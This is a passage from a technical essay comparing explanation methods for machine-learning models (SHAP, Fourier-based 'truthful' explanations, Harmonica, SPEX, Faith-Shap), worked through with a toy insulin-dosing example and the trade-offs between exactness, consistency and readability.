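Defenders of exactness can reply that dividing up one output was never meant to predict others. Günther and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that the methods themselves evaluate the model at other inputs, so it is fair to ask what we can learn about those inputs from the results. They also doubt that anyone can formally judge an explanation method while treating each explanation in isolation.

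The reply works better for Sundararajan and colleagues' account of blame and credit than for SHAP. Lundberg and Lee offer a function that gives an output for every mask, and KernelSHAP fits that function to the model's outputs for those masks, so they have little reason to object if a reader uses it.

Some readers do use attributions this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. But a Shapley value can also be zero because effects cancel out. If the dose is 1 unit for sign A alone, 3 for C alone and 2 for both, A adds 1 unit when it is counted before C and subtracts 1 when it is counted after. Its Shapley value is zero, although removing it from a patient who has both signs raises the dose from 2 to 3.

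If exact explanations only divide up the output for the input being explained, the natural way to answer a what-if question is to run the model again, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, as long as the output cannot change faster than the input. The doctor's question needs only one run, and an exact Shapley calculation for all three signs already includes it, because the output for A and B is in the table. This approach is not available to someone who has the explanation but cannot run the model, such as a loan applicant who wants to know what to change before applying again.

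## The case for one explanation that holds everywhere

A loan applicant who cannot run the model has to answer what-if questions from the explanation alone, which works only if the explanation stays the same when the question changes. Zhang and colleagues open the 2022 version of their paper with this kind of question, from users in other fields who need to know how a model reacts if one factor changes. They treat efficiency as the requirement to give up.

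Besides the insulin story, the paper gives an example from a model that classifies movie reviews. In one review, SHAP gives the word "very" a weight of 19.9 percentage points, but removing the word lowers the model's output by only 9.1 points, from 97.8% to 88.7%. Removing it also changes the weights of the other words. In the later version of the paper, the weight is 15.0 points and the drop is 6.6 points, so in both versions the drop is less than half the weight.

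A single readable function must also be wrong somewhere, but Zhang and colleagues argue that an inexact explanation need not be false. It can describe the readable part of a model correctly and leave out the rest. They compare this to explaining a person's behaviour, where something remains unclear however much evidence we have.

The 2022 version rewrites the doctor's explanation this way, giving A, B and C fixed weights of 1, 1 and 1.5. These account for 3.5 of the 4 units, and the other half unit comes from the way the signs act together. If C is absent, A and B keep their weights and account for 2 of the 3 units, leaving 1 unexplained. The doctor sees the same weights each time and knows how much of the dose they leave out. These weights would be right for some values of the six doses the story omits, but not for the values in the insulin table.

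### Splitting the model into terms that do not overlap

We cannot find the readable part of a model by crossing out the complicated terms in its formula. The insulin table has the formula a + b + 3c + ab − ac − bc. Dropping the last three terms leaves a + b + 3c, which is off by one in four of the eight rows. This happens because the terms overlap. Whenever ac is 1, c is also 1, so part of the effect of ac belongs in C's weight.

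The coding with +1 for a kept feature and −1 for a removed one gets rid of the overlap. For n features x₁, …, xₙ in this coding, we can write any model of the masks in exactly one way as

f(x) = Σ f̂_S χ_S(x)

Here S runs over all 2^n sets of features, and χ_S is the product of the features in S, with χ_S = 1 for the empty set. This is the Fourier expansion of f, and f̂_S is the Fourier coefficient of S. Waldorp, Marsman and Borsboom (2020) use the same expansion in *Reliability of decisions based on tests* to study pass-or-fail decisions, and compare the products to the sines and cosines of ordinary Fourier analysis. Mathematicians call the products parity functions because χ_S is +1 if the mask removes an even number of the features in S and −1 if it removes an odd number.

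Each coefficient is the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over all masks. For any non-empty set S, this is half the difference between the average output where the product is +1 and the average output where it is −1. With x, y and z for the signs A, B and C, the insulin table gives:

| Product | Average dose where it is +1 | Average dose where it is −1 | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant) | 2.25 | none | 2.25 |
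| x | 2.75 | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| y | 2.75 | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| z | 3.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| xy | 2.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| xz | 2 | 2.5 | −0.25 |
| yz | 2 | 2.5 | −0.25 |
| xyz | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |

The coefficient of z is 1, half of C's weight of 2, because z changes by 2 (from −1 to +1) when the patient has C.

Any two different products have the same sign at exactly half of the masks and opposite signs at the other half, so multiplied together they average to zero. Functions with this property are called orthogonal. In this coding, the best coefficient for one product does not depend on which other products the explanation contains, so we can safely remove terms.

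### Parseval's identity and the truthful gap

If we square the whole expansion, we get the square of each term and a cross term for each pair of different products. The square of a product is always 1, and the cross terms average to zero over all masks. This leaves Parseval's identity:

average of f² = Σ f̂_S²

In the insulin table, the squared doses add up to 54, so their average is 6.75. The squares of the seven non-zero coefficients also add up to 6.75.

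Let K be a set of products that the reader can follow, and let the readable class G contain every weighted sum of them. If K contains only the constant and the single features, G is the class of linear functions. Let ‖f − g‖² be the mean squared error of g over all masks. Zhang and colleagues define the truthful gap of an explanation function g as ‖f − g‖² minus the smallest mean squared error of any function in G. They call g truthful if the gap is zero.

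They then prove a simple formula for the gap:

1. By Parseval's identity, applied to f − g, the error ‖f − g‖² is the sum of (f̂_S − ĝ_S)² over all sets S.
2. A product outside K has no coefficient in g, so it adds f̂_S² to the error whatever g is.
3. The best function in G copies the model's coefficient for every product in K, and only the errors from outside K remain.
4. Subtracting the two errors gives: truthful gap = Σ (f̂_S − ĝ_S)², where the sum runs over the products in K.

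Each readable class has exactly one truthful explanation, the one with the model's own coefficients. This explanation is the orthogonal projection of f onto G. The remaining error is orthogonal to every readable function, so no change to the weights could reduce it. Zhang and colleagues therefore object to calling the unreadable part a fitting error.

For the insulin table, the truthful linear explanation is

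2.25 + 0.5x + 0.5y + z = 0.25 + a + b + 2c

This function also had the smallest error among single explanations when we split the table by C. Its mean squared error is 3 × 0.25² = 0.1875, which comes entirely from the three pair terms. The doses have a variance of 1.6875, so the linear part accounts for 89% of the variation.

| Explanation function | Truthful gap | Mean squared error | Dose for A, B and C (model: 4) | Dose for A and B (model: 3) |
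|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 + a + b + 2c (truthful) | 0 | 0.1875 | 4.25 | 2.25 |
| a + b + 2c (SHAP) | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 + a + b + c | 0.3125 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |

SHAP's function has the right weights but a constant that is too low by 0.25, and 0.25² is its truthful gap.

The truthful explanation does little for the doctor. It gives C the same weight as SHAP's function does, so it is equally wrong about the effect of removing C, and it is also off by 0.25 for this patient. The third function gives the right dose in both cases but has by far the largest gap of the three, because the gap counts all eight masks equally. The truthful explanation does give the doctor a fixed set of weights with the smallest average error, plus a leftover amount for any patient whose dose the model has already calculated. For a new what-if question, the leftover is unknown until someone runs the model.

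### Choosing the readable terms

The definition works for any choice of K. If we add the product xy to the linear terms, the truthful explanation gains 0.25xy and its error drops to 0.125, while the other coefficients don't change. If we add all three pairs, the explanation equals the model. We can also restrict K to certain features; *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) studies such approximations. The explanation using only A and B is 2.25 + 0.5x + 0.5y + 0.25xy. For a patient with both signs, it gives 3.5 units, the average of the dose with C and the dose without it.

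Zhang and colleagues suggest that K could also contain a single product of four features, if people can easily understand it as an important factor. But in the +1 and −1 coding, the product x₁x₂x₃x₄ indicates whether an even number of the features are missing, not whether all four are present, and doctors rarely think about symptoms that way. Expressing "all four are present" in this coding requires all 16 products of those features. The problem disappears if K contains every product up to a certain order, because the readable class is then the same in both codings.

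### What a truthful weight means

Researchers studied the best linear approximation of such a function long before anyone proposed using it to explain neural networks. Hammer and Holzman (1992), in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory*, trace a formula for its coefficients back to a 1961 study of switching functions, which engineers used to design electrical circuits. They also show that the best linear approximation is the only linear function with the same average output as the original and, for each feature, the same average change in output when that feature is added, so each feature's weight equals that average change.

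C adds an average of 2 units across the four possible sets of other signs, so its weight of 2 is accurate as an average. But C adds a different amount for the patient the doctor is asking about, who has A and B.

In game theory, this average is called the Banzhaf value and measures a player's power in a group. It averages over sets of other features, while the Shapley value averages over the orders in which features can be added. Each feature in a k-feature term of the 0-or-1 formula therefore gets 1/2^(k−1) of the term's coefficient instead of 1/k. These fractions are equal when k is 1 or 2, and no term in the insulin formula has more than two features, so the two values give the same weights here.

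SHAP and the truthful linear explanation can differ greatly when the model has longer terms. Suppose a model outputs 1 if all ten of its features are present and 0 otherwise. SHAP assigns 0.1 to each feature, for a total of 1. The truthful linear explanation assigns about 0.002 to each, and for the full input it gives about 0.011 instead of 1. Its mean squared error is still below 0.001, because the model outputs 0 at all but one of the 1,024 masks. But it is almost useless to a user who wants to know why the model output 1.

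Hammer and Holzman also looked for the best linear approximation that matches the original function at the empty and full masks. For the insulin table, this is a + b + 2c, the function from SHAP. The extra error of 0.0625 is therefore the smallest possible for a linear approximation that is exact at both masks.

### Which masks count

Zhang and colleagues say that LIME's explanations are not truthful because LIME does not sample all masks with equal probability. But their general definition of the truthful gap requires only a distance between functions, and a weighted average over masks also provides one. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) derives the best approximation when each feature is present independently with its own probability. This approximation is again a projection, using a new set of orthogonal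 products, one for each set of features. *Faith-Shap* (2022) covers more general weights, as well as explanations with interaction terms of any order.

The choice of weights can change the answer considerably. If each of the three signs is present with probability 0.9, the formula from Marichal and Mathonet gives

0.81 + a + b + 1.2c

as the best linear explanation of the insulin table. This gives 4.01 units for all three signs and 2.81 for A and B, so both answers are now close to the model's doses of 4 and 3. The price is a larger error for patients who have only C, where the explanation gives 2.01 units instead of 3.

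Equal weights simplify the mathematics, but they can emphasize unusual inputs. A random mask of a 20-word sentence removes about ten words, so the truthful explanation mostly describes how the model reacts to sentences with half their words missing. Waldorp and colleagues also call equal probabilities unrealistic for test questions and extend their analysis to unequal probabilities. An explanation with unequal weights can still be consistent, as long as the weights stay the same for every question about the patient.

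### Estimating the coefficients from a sample of masks

With three signs, we can calculate every coefficient from the table. With 20 words, an exact calculation needs more than a million model outputs, so Zhang and colleagues use two methods from learning theory to estimate the coefficients from a random sample of masks.

The low-degree algorithm, which Linial, Mansour and Nisan published in 1993, takes the definition of a coefficient literally. It draws T masks at random, runs the model on them, and estimates f̂_S by the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over the sample. Suppose the model's outputs lie between −B and B. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can stray from the true average, implies that

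T ≥ (2B²/ε²) ln(2|K|/δ)

masks are enough for all the estimates to be within ε of the true coefficients, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here |K| is the number of products in K. The proof bounds the chance of a large error for one coefficient by 2exp(−Tε²/(2B²)) and multiplies it by the number of coefficients.

For a 20-word sentence and a model with outputs between 0 and 1, a linear explanation has 21 coefficients. About 5,400 masks are enough to estimate all of them to within 0.05 with 95% probability. Adding a coefficient for each of the 190 pairs of words raises the number of masks only to about 7,200, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of coefficients, |K|. Greater precision requires many more masks, since halving the allowed error ε quadruples the number needed.

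The errors of the separate coefficients also add up. In the worst case, where all 211 coefficients are off by 0.05, the truthful gap would be 0.53, which is very large for outputs between 0 and 1. The expected gap is much smaller, at most |K|B²/T, or about 0.03 in this example.

Some of this error is avoidable. If a model always outputs 1, the low-degree estimate for a feature is just an average of random +1s and −1s, which is usually not quite zero. A regression that fits all coefficients together would notice that a constant explains every output. Harmonica, the second method, is a regression of this kind. It chooses the coefficients α_S that minimize

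Σ (g(x) − f(x))² + λ Σ |α_S|

where the first sum runs over the sampled masks, g is the explanation function with coefficients α_S, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large coefficients. Statisticians call this a LASSO regression, and its penalty tends to set small coefficients to exactly zero.

Hazan, Klivans and Yuan (2017), in *Hyperparameter Optimization*, developed Harmonica to choose a neural network's settings before training. Each setting is a yes-or-no variable, and the output is the error of the trained network. Getting one output requires training a whole network, so the method had to work with few samples. Their version searches all products of these variables up to a given order and keeps the largest coefficients, whereas Zhang and colleagues let the user choose K and keep the whole fit.

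Harmonica's guarantee requires the model to be approximately sparse, which means two things here. The absolute values of all its Fourier coefficients must add up to at most some number s, and the squares of the coefficients outside K must add up to at most ε/4. Then a sample of order (s²/ε) log|K|, up to further logarithmic factors, is enough for an explanation with a mean squared error of at most ε. The main steps of the proof are:

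1. At most 4s²/ε coefficients can be as large as ε/(4s), since otherwise their absolute values would add up to more than s. The proof treats those that lie in K, together with the constant, as the signal.
2. The squares of the smaller coefficients add up to at most ε/4, and so do the squares of those outside K. Together they act as noise with a mean square of at most ε/2.
3. A theorem from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a few large numbers from a limited set of measurements, shows that the regression recovers the signal despite this noise.

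For decision trees, the number of samples Harmonica needs grows with 1/ε, while the bound for the low-degree algorithm grows with 1/ε². Zhang and colleagues mainly use Harmonica, and they report that it also needs fewer samples in practice.

But Harmonica's guarantee bounds total error and does not ensure that the explanation is truthful. In the insulin table, the squares of the coefficients outside the linear class add up to 0.1875, so ε cannot be smaller than 0.75. An explanation could satisfy this bound with a truthful gap of 0.56, nine times the gap of SHAP's function, and a larger sample would not improve the bound. The method does better than its guarantee because, as the sample grows with λ fixed, the penalty matters less and the fit approaches the truthful explanation. The low-degree bound is weaker for small errors, but it applies directly to the coefficients and does not assume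 that the model is sparse.

### When the readable part is empty

The 2022 version of the paper acknowledges that deep networks need not be approximately sparse. The later version defends the assumption. Zhang and colleagues argue that if a model is not approximately sparse, much of its behaviour lies in many different products, especially high-order ones, and no existing algorithm could explain it consistently and meaningfully. By this argument, Harmonica's guarantee covers only models that are already close to readable.

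A very simple model can also fail the assumption. For example, f = x₁x₂ is 1 if both features are present or both are missing, and −1 otherwise. Its only nonzero Fourier coefficient is for the pair of features, so the truthful linear explanation is the zero function. This explanation has a truthful gap of zero, but its mean squared error is 1, which is all of the model's variation. Harmonica's guarantee is uninformative here, because ε has to be at least 4 and the zero function already has an error of 1.

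For example, a dosing model might recommend 4 units to patients with exactly one of two signs and none to everyone else. The truthful linear explanation gives 2 units for every patient and a weight of zero for each sign. Both weights are correct as averages, because each sign adds 4 units for half of the patients and subtracts 4 for the other half. But a reader could easily conclude that the signs do not matter, even though adding or removing either one always changes the dose by 4 units. Shapley values would not prevent this mistake, because they are also zero for both signs.

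The same cancellation can affect one feature among many. Hammer and Holzman prove that a feature with no effect always gets a weight of zero, but they also show that a feature that does have an effect can get zero too. In their example with five variables, the fifth appears in three terms of the formula but drops out of the best linear approximation because its average effect is zero.

How much a linear explanation captures depends on how much the model's output changes when a few inputs flip. Waldorp and colleagues note that functions whose output is stable under such flips have larger coefficients on small sets of features. For example, a majority vote of three has the expansion (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2, and its linear part accounts for three quarters of the variance. The parity function x₁x₂ is the opposite case, since flipping either input alone changes its output.

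Adding the pair x₁x₂ to the readable terms makes the explanation exact, but the same problem arises with more features. For the product of n features, the truthful explanation is zero unless K contains that product. The truthful gap can be zero despite this failure, because it measures only the part of the model inside the readable class. Along with the weights, a user therefore needs the mean squared error on a fresh sample of random masks, which does detect the failure.

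## The case for longer or more numerous explanations

If an explanation has a large error on fresh masks, the user can add terms to it or use several explanations instead of one. Zhang and colleagues support both options. They regard terms such as xᵢxⱼ as easy to understand and argue that approximate consistency is enough for most applications.

### Terms for features that act together

The usual extra terms come from cooperative game theory. The economist John Harsanyi asked in 1958 how much a group of players achieves beyond what the smaller groups inside it already account for. This amount is the group's Harsanyi dividend, also known as its Möbius coefficient. For a model, the dividend of a set of features S is

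d(S) = v(S) − Σ d(T)

where v(S) is again the output when the method keeps only S, minus the output when it keeps nothing. The sum runs over the non-empty sets T that lie inside S and are smaller than S.

In the insulin table, each sign's own dividend is the dose for that sign alone: 1 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. The dose for A and B together is 3 units, and their own dividends account for 2 of these, so the pair has a dividend of 1. The dose for A and C together is also 3 units, but their own dividends add up to 4, so this pair has a dividend of −1. The same is true of B and C. These six dividends add up to 4, which is the dose for all three signs, so the full set has a dividend of zero.

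The dose for any mask is the sum of the dividends of all the sets it keeps, which gives the formula

a + b + 3c + ab − ac − bc

This is the consistent and efficient explanation from before, and it answers the doctor's question. Removing C from a patient with all three signs removes the terms 3c, −ac and −bc, so the dose falls by 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 unit. For a patient with C alone, removing C lowers the dose by 3 units. The truthful linear explanation must use a single weight of 2 for both cases.

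The price is length. With 16 features, the number of terms grows as follows:

| Highest order allowed | Terms, including the constant | Terms that contain a given feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 1 |
| 2 | 137 | 16 |
| 3 | 697 | 121 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 32,768 |

The last column is the relevant one for questions about removing a single feature. The answer depends on at most 16 terms at second order, which a patient reader could still add up, and on up to 121 at third order.

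### When the model has more terms than the explanation

A user who stops at second order must decide what to do with the model's higher-order dividends. Deleting them would usually make the explanation wrong at the original input. Several methods instead spread them over the remaining terms.

The Shapley-Taylor index leaves dividends below the highest allowed order unchanged. According to the formulas in *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), it divides the dividend of each larger set equally among that set's subsets of the highest allowed order. If the highest allowed order is two, for example, a dividend for three features is split equally among their three pairs. The terms still add up to the model's output at the original input.

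*Faith-Shap* fits all the terms together. It uses the same weights as KernelSHAP, so the fit is exact at the empty and full masks. At first order, it gives the Shapley values. It is the only weighted fit of this kind that satisfies versions of Shapley's axioms extended to interaction terms.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) proposed a third method in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*. Their n-Shapley values are a sequence of explanations, where n is the highest order allowed, not the number of features. The sequence starts with the Shapley values at n = 1 and ends with a complete decomposition of the model. At n = 2, each pair gets its Shapley interaction index, an older measure equal to the pair's own dividend plus a share of the dividend of every larger set containing the pair. Each single feature gets its Shapley value minus half the sum of its pair terms.

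These methods can disagree. Suppose a model recommends 1 unit to patients with all three signs and nothing to anyone else. Its only non-zero dividend belongs to the full set, and the second-order explanations give these doses:

| Explanation | No signs | One sign | Two signs | All three | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.042 |
| Faith-Shap, and n-Shapley values with n = 2 | 0 | −0.17 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.021 |
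| Truthful | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.016 |

Shapley-Taylor is the only one of these that gives the right dose for patients with a single sign, but it has the largest error overall. Faith-Shap and the n-Shapley values agree here, though they can differ when a model has more than three features. The truthful explanation, which Kang and colleagues call the Faith-Banzhaf index, has the smallest error but is the only one that gives the wrong dose for patients with all three signs.

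If the model has no terms above the allowed order, all of these explanations reproduce it at every mask. Shapley-Taylor has no larger dividends to divide, so its terms are the model's own dividends. Faith-Shap fits the model with zero error. For n-Shapley values, the corrections remove the shares of larger dividends from each term. In the insulin table, C has a Shapley value of 2 and two pair terms of −1. Subtracting half of each pair term gives 2 + ½ + ½ = 3, which is C's dividend.

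The Shapley interaction index does not have this property if we add its pair terms to the Shapley values. For the insulin table, that gives a + b + 2c + ab − ac − bc, which is 1 unit too low in every row that contains C. The Shapley values of both features in a pair already include half of the pair's dividend, so adding the pair terms overcounts these dividends.

Zhang and colleagues tested these methods on small polynomials with three features. Their second-order results agree with this analysis, but at third order they report that Shapley-Taylor gives the wrong output at six of the eight masks. This cannot be right, because a third-order explanation of three features contains every dividend and must match the whole table. In the same results, they list one of the polynomial's own outputs as +0.449 when it is −0.449. They also say it is unclear whether Faith-Shap can, in theory, compute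 accurate coefficients for higher-order functions. It can whenever the model's order does not exceed the allowed order, although an estimate from a sample of masks can still be inaccurate.

### Finding a few large interactions among many

For an input of 1,000 words, an explanation up to third order could have about 167 million terms. No method can estimate them one by one, and no one could read the result. Longer explanations are practical at this scale only if nearly all the terms are close to zero and a method can find the rest without checking every term.

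Kang and colleagues developed SPEX for this purpose. It looks for large Fourier coefficients as follows:

1. It chooses masks in a pattern that sorts all 2^n coefficients into 256 groups, and calculates the sum of each group from the model's outputs. If only a few coefficients are large, most groups contain at most one of them.
2. It repeats this with certain features flipped in every mask, from kept to removed or the reverse. A flip changes the sign of a coefficient if it affects an odd number of the features in that coefficient's product. The pattern of sign changes therefore identifies the product.
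3. The small coefficients in a group can disturb this pattern. SPEX therefore chooses the flips according to an error-correcting code, the kind of code that lets a receiver repair a message after some of its bits have changed.
4. It does all this for three different groupings. When it finds a coefficient in one grouping, it subtracts that coefficient from the others, which can expose further coefficients there.

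For inputs of about 1,000 to 2,000 features, this takes about 43,000 model runs.

An earlier algorithm from the same group searched for large dividends directly, but it failed in practice because dividends amplify noise. A dividend for ten features adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so independent errors of 0.01 in the outputs typically produce an error of 0.32 in the dividend. A Fourier coefficient is an average over masks, so the errors tend to cancel. Once SPEX has found the large Fourier coefficients, it can convert them into dividends.

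Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, where the features were words, and on two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA. The features in DROP were the words of a passage that calls for counting or arithmetic, and those in HotpotQA were sentences from several Wikipedia articles. For each input, they compared the explanation with the model on 10,000 random masks and reported R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the explanation accounts for.

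| Input | Average number of terms in SPEX | R² of SPEX | R² of LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 209 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 96 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

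An explanation with interactions can therefore be shorter than a linear one. For the longest reviews, SPEX needed 82 terms, while a linear explanation that weighted every word had more than a thousand, yet its R² was only 0.59.

But these explanations are far from exact. In the longest reviews, SPEX left 29% of the variation unexplained, compared with 41% for LIME, and on the question-answering data it often left 40% or more. Long reviews also probably don't involve fewer interactions than short ones. SPEX always uses the same number of groups, so in a longer input more small coefficients fall into each group and may make the larger ones harder to detect. The count of terms is best read as the number of interactions SPEX could find.

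The number of terms also depends on how they are coded. SPEX counts Fourier products, and a single product of four words can expand into as many as 16 dividends. A list of 82 Fourier terms could therefore become much longer when written as dividends, the form most readers would want.

### Interactions that build on smaller ones

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found a regularity that reduces both the number of model runs and this translation problem. When a product of several features has a large coefficient, the products left after dropping one feature usually have large coefficients too. To measure this, they listed the largest coefficients and computed, for each one, the share of these smaller products that was also on the list. Suppose the list contains the constant, A, B and the pair AC. Dropping C from the pair gives A, which is on the list, but dropping A gives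 C, which is not, so the pair scores ½. The other three score 1, so the average is 7/8. In their examples from film reviews and image captions, the average was always above 80%.

If the list of Fourier terms also includes every smaller product contained in each term, the explanation has no more dividends than Fourier terms. For example, the constant, x, y and xy can express the same functions as the constant, a, b and ab. The large coefficients of these models nearly meet this condition, so translating the Fourier terms into dividends should lengthen the list much less than in the worst case.

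ProxySPEX uses the same regularity to run the model fewer times. It draws random masks, runs the model on them and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. Gradient-boosted trees are many small decision trees whose predictions are added together, with each tree correcting the errors of the ones before it. A tree first splits the masks on one feature and then splits each branch on another, so it tends to find an interaction by first finding smaller parts of it. The method then calculates the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set of trees. On film reviews and image captions, ProxySPEX reached the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs.

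This approach has trouble with models like the one that gives 4 units to patients with exactly one of two signs. Neither sign alone changes the average dose, so splitting on either one first doesn't improve a tree's fit. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do worse on functions that have interactions without the corresponding lower-order effects. The method is therefore weakest on models where a linear explanation fails completely.

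Evidence that few interactions are enough comes mostly from relatively small models. The largest language model in either paper's accuracy tests had 8 billion parameters. Both papers also cite proofs by other researchers that neural networks can have sparse interactions. But a user cannot tell from these results how many terms a particular model needs for a particular input.

### Can anyone read 200 terms?

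Kang and colleagues concede that going through interactions by hand can be slow, and Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are harder to parse than weights for single features. Neither group reports testing whether people understand the model better with these explanations.

The closest evidence comes from HotpotQA, where people had marked the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX's interactions matched these marks better than Faith-Shap's or Faith-Banzhaf's did. In one example with 128 sentences, SPEX's most important interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences people had marked. This suggests that the top interactions can make sense to a reader, but it provides little evidence about the rest, which are also needed to predict the model's output.

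A second example shows how a user might act on such a list. Kang and colleagues gave language models a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The last sentence of the story warns that pulling the lever may cause physical strain. The correct answer is not to pull it, but Llama 3.2 3B gave this answer only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative weights to many words in the warning, although the warning is a reason for the correct answer. When Kang and colleagues deleted the warning, accuracy rose to 20.8%. The explanation therefore led to a surprising but correct prediction. However, that prediction relied heavily on the weights of single words, so the example is weak evidence for the value of interactions.

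The user could also have a computer read the explanation. Butler and colleagues use an optimization program to search the explanation for the features whose joint removal would change the output most. Removing the features it chose changed the model's output over 20% more than removing those chosen from a linear explanation. A loan applicant could use such a program to ask what-if questions without access to the lender's model. But the explanation would then be a smaller copy of the model that takes less computation to run, and the applicant would have to trust its answers without following how it reached them. If that is acceptable, there seems to be little reason to limit the explanation to 200 terms instead of allowing 20,000.

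### Several explanations for one model

The alternative is to keep each explanation short and use more than one. Zhang and colleagues start with Harmonica-local, which fits a function only to masks near the input of interest. For the insulin table, we can fit a linear function to the full mask and the three masks that remove one sign. Without the penalty on large coefficients, the result is 1 + a + b + c, which is exact for those four masks and wrong for the others.

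Harmonica-anchor makes such fits in several places:

1. It picks k masks at random as anchors.
2. It draws a larger random sample of masks and runs the model on them.
3. It assigns each sampled mask to the nearest anchor, for example the one that differs from it in the fewest features.
4. For each anchor, it fits one explanation function to that anchor's masks, using the same penalized regression as Harmonica.

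Suppose the anchors are the empty mask and the full mask. Patients with at most one sign then get the explanation a + b + 3c, and patients with two or three signs get 1 + a + b + c. Together these reproduce all eight doses. The same two groups would give a perfect fit for any model with three features, because each explanation has four coefficients and only four masks to fit. With 16 features, by contrast, two linear explanations would have 34 coefficients for 65,536 outputs, so a perfect fit would be evidence that the model is simple.

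Splitting the table by C is a fairer test, since C's weight cannot help the fit. The two explanations from that split reduce the mean squared error from 0.1875 to 0.0625. Within each group z is constant, so the Fourier terms xz and yz become linear. Their squared coefficients add up to 0.125, which equals the reduction in error. The remaining error comes from the interaction between A and B, which is present in both groups.

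The two explanations can also be written as one:

−0.25 + 1.5a + 1.5b + 3c − ac − bc

This function gives the same dose as the first explanation when C is absent and the same dose as the second when C is present. So a doctor with two linear explanations has the same information as a doctor with one explanation that includes two pairs. The first doctor's explanation is inconsistent, unlike the second's, only because the first doctor's readable class is smaller. Similarly, with 16 features, splitting on one feature gives two explanations with 16 useful numbers each, and the equivalent single explanation has 32 terms. Whether inconsistency or length is preferable depends on which form people find easier to use.

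### Counting explanations

Zhang and colleagues measure inconsistency as log k, where k is the number of explanation functions. With base-2 logarithms, one explanation has an inconsistency of 0 and two have an inconsistency of 1. If every mask has its own explanation, the inconsistency is n, the number of features. The eight Shapley explanations of the insulin table have an inconsistency of 3.

The count does not reflect how much the explanations differ. Two functions that disagree by a thousandth of a unit count the same as two that disagree by 10 units. Zhang and colleagues recognize this and offer a constrained version of Harmonica-anchor. It fits all the explanations together by minimizing

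average squared error + λ₁ × average size of the coefficients + λ₂ × average distance from the mean explanation

The distance is measured between each explanation's coefficients and the average coefficients of all k explanations. When λ₂ is zero, the explanations can differ freely. As λ₂ grows, they become more alike and the error tends to rise. The user chooses λ₂ based on how much change between explanations they can tolerate.

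The count also leaves out length. Nine second-order explanations of 16 features have an inconsistency of 3.2, but together they contain 9 × 137 = 1,233 coefficients. A single third-order explanation has 697 and is perfectly consistent. More explanations also mean less data for each. If nine anchors share a sample of 2,000 masks, each explanation has about 220 on average from which to estimate its 137 coefficients. Harmonica's theoretical guarantee also does not apply to these explanations, because it assumes masks drawn uniformly from the whole table, and the Fourier products are generally not orthogonal on the masks nearest to one anchor.

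Another drawback is that users have to know which explanation applies. A doctor can easily check whether a patient has C, but finding the nearest of nine random masks means comparing the patient with each mask on all 16 features, and removing one feature can change which mask is nearest. Because the anchors are random, rerunning the method with new ones may also give a different explanation for the same question, even though the model has not changed.

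Decision trees avoid this difficulty because they define each region by a short series of tests on features. Zhang and colleagues mention one such method, model extraction, which builds a decision tree to imitate the original model, but they criticize it and similar methods for relying on heuristics without theoretical guarantees. A standard tree gives one fixed output per region, which can be a poor substitute for a linear function. If a tree splits the insulin table on C and then on A, its four regions have a mean squared error of 0.375, twice that of the best single linear explanation. Putting a linear function in each region helps. The smallest such tree splits only on C and has one test, two short formulas and a third of the original error. The doctor can always tell which formula to use.

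## Whether truthfulness is the strongest guarantee a consistent explanation can give

A doctor who wants one formula for every patient cannot split the table into regions. For such users, Zhang and colleagues recommend truthfulness and call it "the best achievable outcome when consistency is required". They base this claim on the impossible trinity theorem, which proves only that a consistent explanation of an unreadable model is wrong for at least one input. The theorem does not compare consistent explanations with each other, so it cannot show that one of them is best.

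The claim rests on the formula for the truthful gap. If the readable functions form a subspace, meaning that any weighted sum of them is also readable, and all masks count equally, then the truthful explanation has a smaller mean squared error than any other readable function. This holds for every model, but it depends on the measure of error, the readable class and the weights of the masks.

### Three explanations with the same weights

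Three linear explanations of the insulin table differ only in their constant. The explanation a + b + 2c is 1 unit too low for two masks and exact for the other six, so raising the constant reduces two errors and creates six new ones.

| Explanation function | Masks with the exact dose | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b + 2c (SHAP) | 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
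| 0.25 + a + b + 2c (truthful) | 0 | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 + a + b + 2c | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Each of the three is the best linear explanation by some measure. The truthful one has the smallest mean squared error, and the last one has the smallest worst-case error.

No linear function is exact for more masks than SHAP's. To see why a linear function can't be exact for seven of the eight masks, suppose one were wrong for only one mask, by an amount e. The coefficient of xyz in the difference between the model and the linear function would then be e/8 or −e/8. But neither function has an xyz term, so e must be zero. The linear function would then match the model for all eight masks, which no linear function can do.

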